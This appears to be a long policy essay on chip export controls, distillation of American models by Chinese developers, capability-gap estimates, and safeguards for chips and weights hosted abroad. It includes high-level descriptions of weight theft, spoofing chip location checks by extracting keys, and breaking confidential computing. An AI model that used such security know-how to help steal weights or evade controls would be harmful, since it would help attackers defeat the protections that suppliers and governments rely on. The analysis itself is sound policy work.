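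Copying also depends on access to chips. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a developer needs advanced chips to make good use of the answers it collects. The company has long supported those controls, but its argument fits what Lambert says about reinforcement learning. If China could buy as many chips as it wanted, its developers could turn stolen answers into strong models faster.

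Copying through an API reduces the policy's benefit but doesn't eliminate it. A developer that keeps the weights still has a lead over its imitators, and can still withdraw a model or fix its faults. The lead may last only months for skills that show up clearly in answers, such as coding, and longer for skills that come mostly from scale. For the few models that could do great harm, a developer can extend the lead by first offering access only to vetted customers.

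The autumn defences will also test the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. If the security agencies are right and the defences work as well as the companies say, Chinese models that begin training in 2027 should fall further behind. If those models keep pace, either the answers are still getting out or Chinese developers needed them less than the US government thought.

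## Whether withholding chips slows Chinese developers

Even developers who copy other companies' models need chips, so chip controls should slow Chinese developers if the controls keep chips out and better methods don't make up for the shortage. The controls have kept out most chips, though far from all. It is much less certain how much this has slowed Chinese developers.

### Chips that reached China anyway

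The most detailed public estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI got the 660,000 by combining two simulations. For the first, it added up the indictments and press reports about chips that went missing from legitimate buyers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Its central guess is that the authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, partly because tax authorities catch a similar share of evasion. Dividing by a quarter would give 1.2 million, but Epoch AI lowered the estimate to about 530,000 because some allegations will prove false and some diverted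 chips never reached China. For the second, it estimated sales inside China, where dealing in these chips is legal, by multiplying the probable number of dealers by what each might sell. That gave about 700,000.

Some of the same chips probably appear in both methods, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and neither had been proved in court when Epoch AI published in April.

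In the larger case, prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company in South-East Asia, which allegedly passed them on to China. The indictment calls the front "Company-1". Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified it, from unnamed sources, as a Bangkok firm called OBON, and named Alibaba as one of several end customers. OBON set up Siam AI, Thailand's national cloud company. Alibaba denied any involvement or any business with Supermicro or OBON, according to The Edge Singapore. The US authorities have not publicly accused Alibaba or OBON.

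The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Tom's Hardware reports that Singapore is investigating the company and that US agencies are examining whether chips went to China. Megaspeed says it follows all the rules, and Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion. The other 50,000 or so processors may have been in warehouses or waiting for installation, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

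Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba at many of its South-East Asian sites, according to Crypto News Navigator. Such rentals were generally lawful before the remote access rule of November 2026, so one company could supply China through both a lawful route and an allegedly illegal one.

Trade records offer a check that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. If the $3.2 billion gap was all smuggled servers at the Supermicro prices, it would be about 180,000 H100 equivalents, some of which are surely already counted in the 660,000.

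### How much computing power each side has

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, 1.2 million of them bought or made legally. The world had about 22 million, so China's share was 8 or 9 per cent. King's projection for 2026 is lower, with China owning less than 5 per cent as much as America. Growth explains part of the difference, because Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is about as large as the world's stock at the start of the year, and little of it has gone to China.

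Chinese companies can add to this by renting chips. King estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents American companies sold between 2022 and 2025 were available to rent. That excludes sales to China, sales to companies that don't offer cloud services, and the chips the leading American developers use themselves. Each 1 per cent of the 9 million that Chinese companies rented would add nearly 5 per cent to China's own stock. Tencent, for example, rents 15,000 chips in Japan, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s.

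Comparing countries can mislead, since much of China's computing power belongs to companies that aren't training frontier models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). I would trust the rough size of this gap more than any of the individual figures. Even if every smuggled chip in Epoch AI's highest estimate were real, China would have had only about an eighth of the world's total at the end of 2025.

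### How far Chinese models trail

Evaluators usually measure how far Chinese developers lag by finding the earliest American model that performs as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between the two releases.

CAISI (2026), the US government's testing body, estimates models' abilities with a statistical method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))), and finds the values that best fit the results. On the scale CAISI reports, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving.

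CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method two months later. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested only hacking, using 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks. Mozilla, a software nonprofit that campaigns for open models, fitted a trend to data from the research group METR on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

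Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, published the latest comparison of open-weight and closed models in December. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he takes the day a developer published a model's weights and looks back for the first closed model with at least the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. He uses a fixed version of the index so that changes to it don't distort the trend.

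| Evaluator | Date (2026) | Model tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills |
| UK AISI | Summer | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Best open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

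The gap has probably narrowed. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released through most of 2025. But the table exaggerates the trend, because the evaluators with the shortest lags also use different tests. CAISI included tests that developers had never seen. On one, which involves rewriting a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On public contest mathematics the two were almost level. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks made its model look only two months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a longer lag on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6).

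How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, as judged by people voting for the result they preferred. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert maths problems, it scored about 39 per cent while some American models came close to 90, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it failed in all 41 attempts to build an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, while the strongest models succeeded 20 times on average. It did complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network once in ten tries.

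Kimi K3.1 Pro is even closer. In October it overtook Meta's new Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Raschka's 64-day lag is counted up to the publication of the model's weights. Moonshot had introduced it 12 days earlier, so the lag at launch was 52 days.

Release dates understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's average gap of seven. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the model four to six months behind, but points out that more progress now happens in each month, so a gap of the same length represents a larger lead than it used to.

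### Why the gap alone proves little

Even if the true gap is seven months, nobody can tell how much of it the controls caused, because nobody can observe a 2026 in which Nvidia sold China everything it wanted. A supporter of controls can say that the gap would then be zero, and a critic can say that it would still be seven months. Smuggled and rented chips, copied answers, published research, and the movement of staff and ideas between companies all narrow the gap.

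IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months, based on how abilities have risen with computing power in the past. It estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining lead is close to the gap that Epoch AI measures, though ChinaTalk warns that other estimates of distillation's effect vary widely.

IFP's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a leak narrows the gap. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Smuggling increased China's stock by a bit more than half, or about 0.6 of a doubling, which is worth about two months. The 600,000 H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong would have added a little over one month more. These estimates assume that developers' shares of the national stock stayed the same, and they ignore differences between training and serving,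 so they are good only for orders of magnitude. They suggest that even large leaks shift the gap by months, and that stopping all smuggling wouldn't change it drastically either.

Better methods also make it harder to judge how much withholding chips slows developers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in abilities, though computing power remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the data he compared. After its first stage of training, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o1 model, as models from larger training runs usually do. But o1 went through far more effective reinforcement learning and scored 142.5 on a general index of abilities, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

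At first sight this helps the critics, because an algorithm needs no export licence. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

With equal staff and a sixteenth of the computing power, a developer would advance at 16^(−0.45), or about 29 per cent, of its rival's speed, and fall more than eight months further behind every year. Chinese developers plainly haven't fallen behind that fast, so either the formula exaggerates the importance of chips or they get most of their advances from other sources. The obvious ones are copying and published research, and I suspect Chinese developers use both.

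Under the formula, computing power would also matter more as AI takes over the research, because the AI systems doing it run on chips. A company with more chips would have more of these researchers as well as more experiments. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, expects that progress could speed up for this reason even if training runs don't get much bigger, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If he is right, a chip shortage that sets China back a few months today could set it back much further in a year or two.

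### The case that the controls don't work

Critics of the chip restrictions can point out that after four years of tightening, Chinese models are closer to the frontier than they were in 2025. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded after Kimi K3 that China had caught up, and that the model overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. The government tests published that month don't support so strong a claim, but the gap is small enough that a few months' delay may not seem worth the lost sales and the disputes with other countries.

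The American companies that trail Moonshot give the critics a better argument. Meta can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, yet its new model scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 175 days behind the leading closed model when it came out, almost twice Kimi K3's lag on Raschka's measure. Moonshot evidently doesn't owe its results to having more chips than Amazon. It might still do better with more of them, but computing power is only one factor in a model's quality, and some companies waste it.

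Some critics go further and say that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. DeepSeek is known for getting a lot out of limited hardware. ChinaTalk doubts that this gives China an advantage, drawing on Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who argues that companies with more computing power can try more ideas. An American developer can also adopt DeepSeek's published methods and run them on 16 times as many chips.

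The controls have also given Huawei a protected market at home, a drawback that model tests can't measure. If Huawei eventually makes good chips in large numbers, the United States will have given up its leverage in exchange for delaying Chinese developers by a few years.

### The case that they do

Chinese developers behave like companies that are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. High prices on the unofficial market also suggest a shortage. Epoch AI found that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A company paying double gets half as many chips for its money, so the controls reduce how many it can buy even when they fail to stop smuggling.

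Chinese chips are not yet an easy substitute for Western ones. According to Epoch AI, their software is prone to bugs and poorly documented, and restrictions on chipmaking machines make large-scale production expensive. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. They can train on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost.

The chip shortage may also have effects that benchmarks don't measure. Testing a model takes one copy and a few thousand questions, but a business needs thousands of copies running all day. A developer with few chips can build an excellent model and still be unable to sell it widely, which limits its income, or to run many agents on its own research. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability, since continued investment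 depends on revenue. If so, supporters of controls would do better to measure how many customers Chinese companies can serve and how many agents they can run than to argue about how many days separate two models.

Chip controls clearly keep China far behind in computing power. The evidence that they hold back the abilities of China's best model is weaker. It fits a delay of several months but can't rule out a much smaller one. A delay of several months is valuable mainly because it gives cyber defenders what UK AISI calls preparation time.

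### What 2027 could settle

Several changes will arrive together, so their effects will be hard to separate. Foreign data centres need licences for large Chinese tenants by 17 February. Huawei is launching a new chip as its stock of foreign memory runs out. American suppliers are hiding more of their models' reasoning. If Chinese models fall behind, supporters of chip controls and of better API defences will both claim credit.

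If supporters of controls are right, the gap on CAISI's private tests should grow again, to ten months or more by the end of the year. IFP calculates that the gap would be 13 months if copying stopped completely and the 16-fold difference stayed the same. The gap should also widen in hard mathematics, long tasks and general knowledge, where model size helps most, and in coding, where copying has helped most.

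If the critics are right, the gap should stay at six months or less even while Chinese developers have a small fraction of American computing power. Mozilla's trend implies that the gap would close entirely. In that trend, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both continued at these rates from September 2026, open models would catch up after about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. A model that mostly learns from its rivals is unlikely to pass them, so if Chinese models did, it would be strong evidence that their developers have methods of their own.

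The gap might also close because Huawei greatly increased its output. That would confirm that chips matter but also show that the United States can no longer withhold them, so both sides would have been partly right.

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, could help separate the causes of Chinese models' progress. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and most of what distillers copy also goes into later stages. OpenAI and Anthropic have now both published their pretraining losses. When a Chinese developer releases a model's weights from before those later stages, outsiders can compare its loss with an American open model's on the same new text. If Chinese models kept pace on this measure while using far less computing power, copied answers would explain little of that result.

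## Whether chips and weights can sit abroad and stay under the supplier's control

The US government tries to keep the best American chips out of China, but it lets American companies ship large numbers of them to friendly countries, where some developers also want to run their closed models. An American company can operate the foreign data centre, or a local company can operate it under conditions that the US government sets. Customers still use the models through an API, but the chips, and sometimes the weights, are in another country.

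### What each side gets

Users in the host country get slightly faster answers. A signal needs at least 0.11 seconds to travel from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back through optical fibre, and a chatbot usually takes several seconds to write its answer. An agent in Abu Dhabi that calls the model 200 times in a row would finish about 20 seconds sooner if the model ran there instead of in Virginia.

Keeping data in the country matters more to a bank or a health ministry, although American authorities can still demand data from an American operator. The host also gets construction work, some skilled jobs and a large customer for its power stations. It gains some leverage over the supplier, because the building stands on its land and uses its electricity.

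The supplier takes on three risks. Spies or employees could copy the weights, somebody could move the chips or rent them to a barred customer, and the host government could seize the site. Stolen weights do the most lasting damage, because a thief needs to copy them only once, whereas smugglers would have to move thousands of chips to build a significant cluster.

### How hard weights are to protect

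RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described 38 ways to steal weights, such as bribing an employee or breaking into a server. It also gave developers a common scale for the risk of theft, with five security levels defined by the strongest attacker each would probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
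| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers |
| 5 | Those powers' top-priority operations |

RAND expected that reaching the highest security level would take years of work and help from national security agencies. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger protections meant to stop most attackers, but its policy did not require them to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

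Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems. At one megabyte a second, copying out Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would take 32 days, giving the developer time to notice. The limit works well against theft over the network, but a building owner with access to the server room can carry out the disks. In Virginia, a developer has to keep foreign spies away from its weights. If it installs the weights in Abu Dhabi, it relies on a foreign state for police protection and its engineers' visas.

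### Operation by an American company

The simplest safeguard is for an American company to run the machines. Its staff decide who enters the server room, which customers get access and which models run, and its managers face American courts if they break a licence condition. The US government relied on this first in the United Arab Emirates. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that in October 2025 it cleared chips for the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, while the Emirati company G42 was still waiting for its own licences.

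Using an American operator requires no new technology, and it makes large-scale diversion unlikely because the operator has little to gain from it and a lot to lose. It protects less well against spies, who can recruit the operator's staff, as Saudi officials did at Twitter. The operator also can't stop a host government from seizing the site with soldiers.

### Chips that report their location

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a "ping". A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A circle of that radius around a server in Abu Dhabi covers the whole UAE and part of Iran. A chip in Shenzhen, 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least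 about 60 milliseconds to reply.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that this protects privacy, because the test gives only a broad area and nothing about the chip's work. An owner could take a chip offline, but its silence would alert BIS. An owner could also extract the key and let a device near the server answer in the chip's place. That may mean attacking the chips one at a time, so rebuilding.tech thinks it may be feasible only for state-backed attackers with physical access.

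Existing chips can respond to pings. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software for its customers. A bipartisan bill, the Chip Security Act, sought to require security features on exported chips, possibly including regular location checks, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

Location checks are good at detecting smuggled chips, but they don't prevent remote access. The 15,000 chips that Tencent rents in Japan would pass any location check because they are where their owner says they are.

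### Encrypted processing

Confidential computing hides the weights from the data center's operator. The developer sends the weights encrypted and requests a signed report on the software the server is running. If the report is satisfactory, the developer releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the server owner's software cannot read.

Nvidia has offered confidential computing since the H100, and it protects weights fairly well against a curious administrator or a hacker who has taken over the operating system. Its main weakness is against attackers with physical access to the chip. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) warned that commercial security features usually aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

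In *TEE.fail* (2025), American researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with the right key could forge the signed report and trick the developer into releasing the weights. A host government could spend far more money and time on such an attack.

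Encryption is still worth having because it forces a thief to tamper with the machines, which guards or cameras may notice. But for now, the supplier also has to trust whoever controls the building.

### Switching chips off remotely

A supplier can easily stop serving a model that it runs, but stopping the chips is harder because their owner can disconnect them and run other software. CNAS describes offline licensing, in which the supplier gives each chip permission to do a fixed amount of work. When the chip has done that work, it slows down or stops until it gets a new permission. If each permission covered 30 days at full speed, a seized cluster running at full speed would slow down or stop within 30 days, even with no network connection.

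A milder version limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Thieves could then use the chips to run models but not to train a very large one.

Both ideas are much less mature than location checks. Some manufacturers already sell licences that switch particular chip features on or off, but Nvidia has publicly opposed anything like a general off switch, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that hackers could exploit one. After the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026, a foreign government would have good reason to refuse chips that Washington could also stop.

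### Inspections

An inspector can count the servers, check serial numbers and look for tampering, which a ping can't detect. But a visit only shows that the chips were there that day. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a Malaysian shell company, ordered 2,400 AI chips, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them to China. Location checks between visits would make this much harder.

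Some sites have continuous outside inspection. At KAUST, a Saudi research university, a consultant approved by the Commerce Department, Alvarez & Marsal, oversees the chips in the Shaheen III supercomputer, a role it discloses in *Verifying the Stack* (2026). The firm points out that the machine ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026, although its builders designed its controls around the conditions of its export licence.

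The ranking is good evidence that strict conditions don't ruin a research centre, but it doesn't show that they would catch a determined cheat. The firm calls KAUST and G42 "flagship proofs, not yet a population", and says both had backing from heads of state, years to plan and individually negotiated licences. Few other hosts will get that much attention. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes a more standard route, a programme that pre-approved data centre operators in return for strict compliance measures, but BIS abolished it in the November 2026 rule, as Holland & Knight notes.

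### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has accepted more of these conditions than almost any other host. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42, and the two companies signed an agreement setting binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments agreed on a larger framework, under which the UAE would host a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and invest in data centres and energy in the United States.

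G42 got its own approval for advanced chips in November 2025. It has to run them in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with screened staff, restricted access, continuous logging and barriers between systems. In February 2026 G42 said it also intended to verify where its chips were and to use cryptography to track the work done on them. Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, told Congress that this voluntary pilot could give American policymakers "total transparency", as Combs (2026) reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*.

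That was probably too optimistic, since a log can record which account used the chips but not who secretly owns the customer. The embassy still describes the tracking system as a pilot. Alvarez & Marsal considers G42's controls proven and says the company built two strong AI models under them. Those models are evidence that engineers can work under the controls, but not that the controls stop misuse.

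The first advanced chips had arrived by May 2026, when the Emirati ambassador said the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026). The embassy gives a target of 500 megawatts in 2026, a tenth of the planned campus. By Sastry and colleagues' figure for a large cluster, 200 megawatts could power up to 160,000 H100s. Heim and Egan's estimate implies that many chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 18 days, so even the first phase would be a serious loss if somebody seized it.

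Iran is a more immediate threat to the site than the Emirati government. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate, OpenAI's part of the campus, as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners now want smaller sites around the country, some underground and some with air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Dispersal would make the chips harder to bomb, but guards and inspectors would have more buildings to cover.

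The licence terms date mostly from July 2026. BIS moved the UAE into a group of favoured partners but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions that the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and its cloud division Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

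The November rule kept this arrangement, so a Dubai bank that wants its own H200s needs a licence, but G42 can import 10,000 without one. G42 still can't rent freely to Chinese companies, because BIS put the new limit on Chinese tenants in the part of the regulations on forbidden users and uses, and the July rule did not exempt approved companies from that part. Neither rule restricts the weights that OpenAI might install in Abu Dhabi.

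Critics doubt that security alone decided these terms. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), BIS also said it would "favorably review" licence applications involving the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, which had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify.

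If G42 had to sell a majority stake to Americans to keep its exemption, it could lose much of its appeal abroad. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising them the same legal and political control they would have over their own equipment. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that pitch, because US law would then apply to the customers' data.

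### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. It offered to help governments build data centres at home and to provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. Partner governments would also invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States. The first project was Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site that G42 builds and OpenAI and Oracle operate.

Under this arrangement, the host country gets a building and a service but no weights, so an American order could still cut its ministries off from ChatGPT. The chips that G42 buys for itself give the UAE more protection, because G42 can use them to run its own models or ones it has downloaded.

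The programme also gives the host some influence as an investor. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI would find it awkward to cut off a country whose funds were paying for its next data centres, though it would still have to obey an American order to do so.

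### Who could hurt whom after a break

If the United States and a host country fell out badly enough for one to cut off the other, the host would control the buildings, electricity and roads, while the supplier would control the closed models, software updates and next generation of chips.

| Time after the break | What the host loses | What the supplier loses |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The closed models and the supplier's engineers | Computing power for the region, and perhaps the chips and any weights on site |
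| First year | New chips, spare parts and updates | Income from the region and the host's investments |
| Three or four years | Most of the site's value, as its chips wear out or age | A customer that may have found another supplier |

In most cases, the supplier could do more damage than the host, and do it sooner. A prepared host could run open-weight models on its remaining chips and lose only some months of progress, but it would struggle to replace the chips. Washington could also punish a host that merely tolerated evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens measures including import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status in the export control system.

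The UAE has unusual ways to retaliate. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and hosts American military bases. EnterpriseAM argues that the UAE's investments give Washington a strong reason to keep supplying chips. These ties also make seizure unlikely, since the UAE needs American protection from Iran and would gain little from taking an American data centre. A host with no American bases and a friendlier relationship with Beijing would be riskier, even with the same safeguards.

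The supplier loses its advantage if weights are stolen, because it can't recover them or make them expire. A developer can limit the loss by choosing which weights to send abroad. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by between two and eight months, so a thief who stole a closed model that old would gain little over downloading an open one for free. Chips and older models can therefore be kept in a friendly country at a tolerable risk, with an American operator, location checks and regular inspections. The strongest weights are safer in the United States until encrypted processing can withstand an attacker who controls the building. Serving them from there adds about a tenth of a second to each request from a user in Abu Dhabi.

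## Whether access can be promised in a way other countries can rely on

As long as the weights of the strongest models stay in the United States, a bank in Lisbon can use those models only while the developer and the US government allow it. This control makes selling access attractive to the US government, which can stop an attacker, withdraw a faulty model or put pressure on a hostile government without having handed over anything it can't get back. It is also the bank's main reason to hesitate. A promise of continued access would reassure the bank only if the US government couldn't easily break it, but a promise it couldn't break at all would remove the control that made the sale safe.

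The conflict is smaller than it looks, because developers and officials cut users off for different reasons. The bank has no objection when a developer closes an attacker's account. It could probably accept a developer withdrawing a dangerous model from everyone, given some warning. It most fears losing access over a trade dispute, or because Washington wants something from Portugal. That fear has some basis, since the Carnegie Endowment describes a "strategy of leverage" whose supporters want to use AI exports to win concessions. A guarantee only against being cut off for leverage might satisfy the bank, but the bank would need some way to find out why it had lost access. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June didn't explain his concern.

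### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman introduced their "panopticon" and "chokepoint" effects in *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article in *International Security*. They argued that many international networks are lopsided, whereas many scholars had assumed that trade makes countries depend on each other fairly equally, giving each a reason to behave. New members join where most others already are, so traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over whoever runs it, and the laws and agencies to give that company orders.

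Their main example was SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist money. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. After President Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, SWIFT suspended some of them again, although European governments opposed his sanctions. Britain, France and Germany then set up INSTEX, their own channel for trade with Iran. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023.

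The United States meets both conditions for AI. The leading developers are American, and BIS can stop them with a letter. Selling access also lets the developers monitor use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives vetted security professionals models with looser filters, generally requires customers to let the company retain their data to look for misuse. Anthropic also reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant".

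One reply to Farrell and Newman is that a state weakens this power by using it. In 2016 Jack Lew, then US Treasury Secretary, warned that too many financial sanctions could push business out of the American system. Japan Today reports that Macron made the same argument about AI at the G7, saying nobody would buy American models that could be shut off at any moment. Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the brief shutoff increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty.

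INSTEX suggests that countries that resent a hub can still find it hard to leave. But a bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas it hardly matters to the bank which AI model its suppliers use. Customers can therefore leave an American model more easily than they could leave SWIFT, so Lew's warning probably applies more strongly to AI than to payments. The exception is the very best models, which have no equally good substitute.

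Another reply is that other countries control supplies the United States depends on. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many magnets and electronic parts, and Washington eased some of its own restrictions to get supplies moving again. European countries might have similar leverage through the machines used to make AI chips.

### What allies have got so far

At the Evian summit, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected foreign partners use the strongest American models despite the June order. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, most of the talks were with Lutnick around the opening dinner, and the partners could be countries or companies. Macron expected progress within weeks. But the leaders' joint statement only asked officials to study how frontier AI might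 affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Two weeks later the Commerce Department withdrew the order, which removed the most urgent reason for a scheme.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 still uses the phrase "trusted partners", for those who can get models before the public does. Juan Londoño, a Cato Institute analyst quoted by PBS, worried about how much discretion the order gives officials in choosing them. When the White House finished its framework in August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. In December there was still no public list of foreign partners and no public criteria for becoming one.

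Project Glasswing has delivered more. Anthropic began it in April with about 50 organisations, which used Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, would join once they met the company's security requirements. The trade publication IDM repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of those countries, including Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but Anthropic would not confirm the list. Business Today (2026) named Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the members.

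Ten days after that announcement, the order stopped all of them from using Mythos 5. Access came back in stages, with the US government more closely involved. In July, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need official approval for the partner lists of their cyber programmes. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Shortly before the order, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Foreign applicants may now have to persuade the US government as well.

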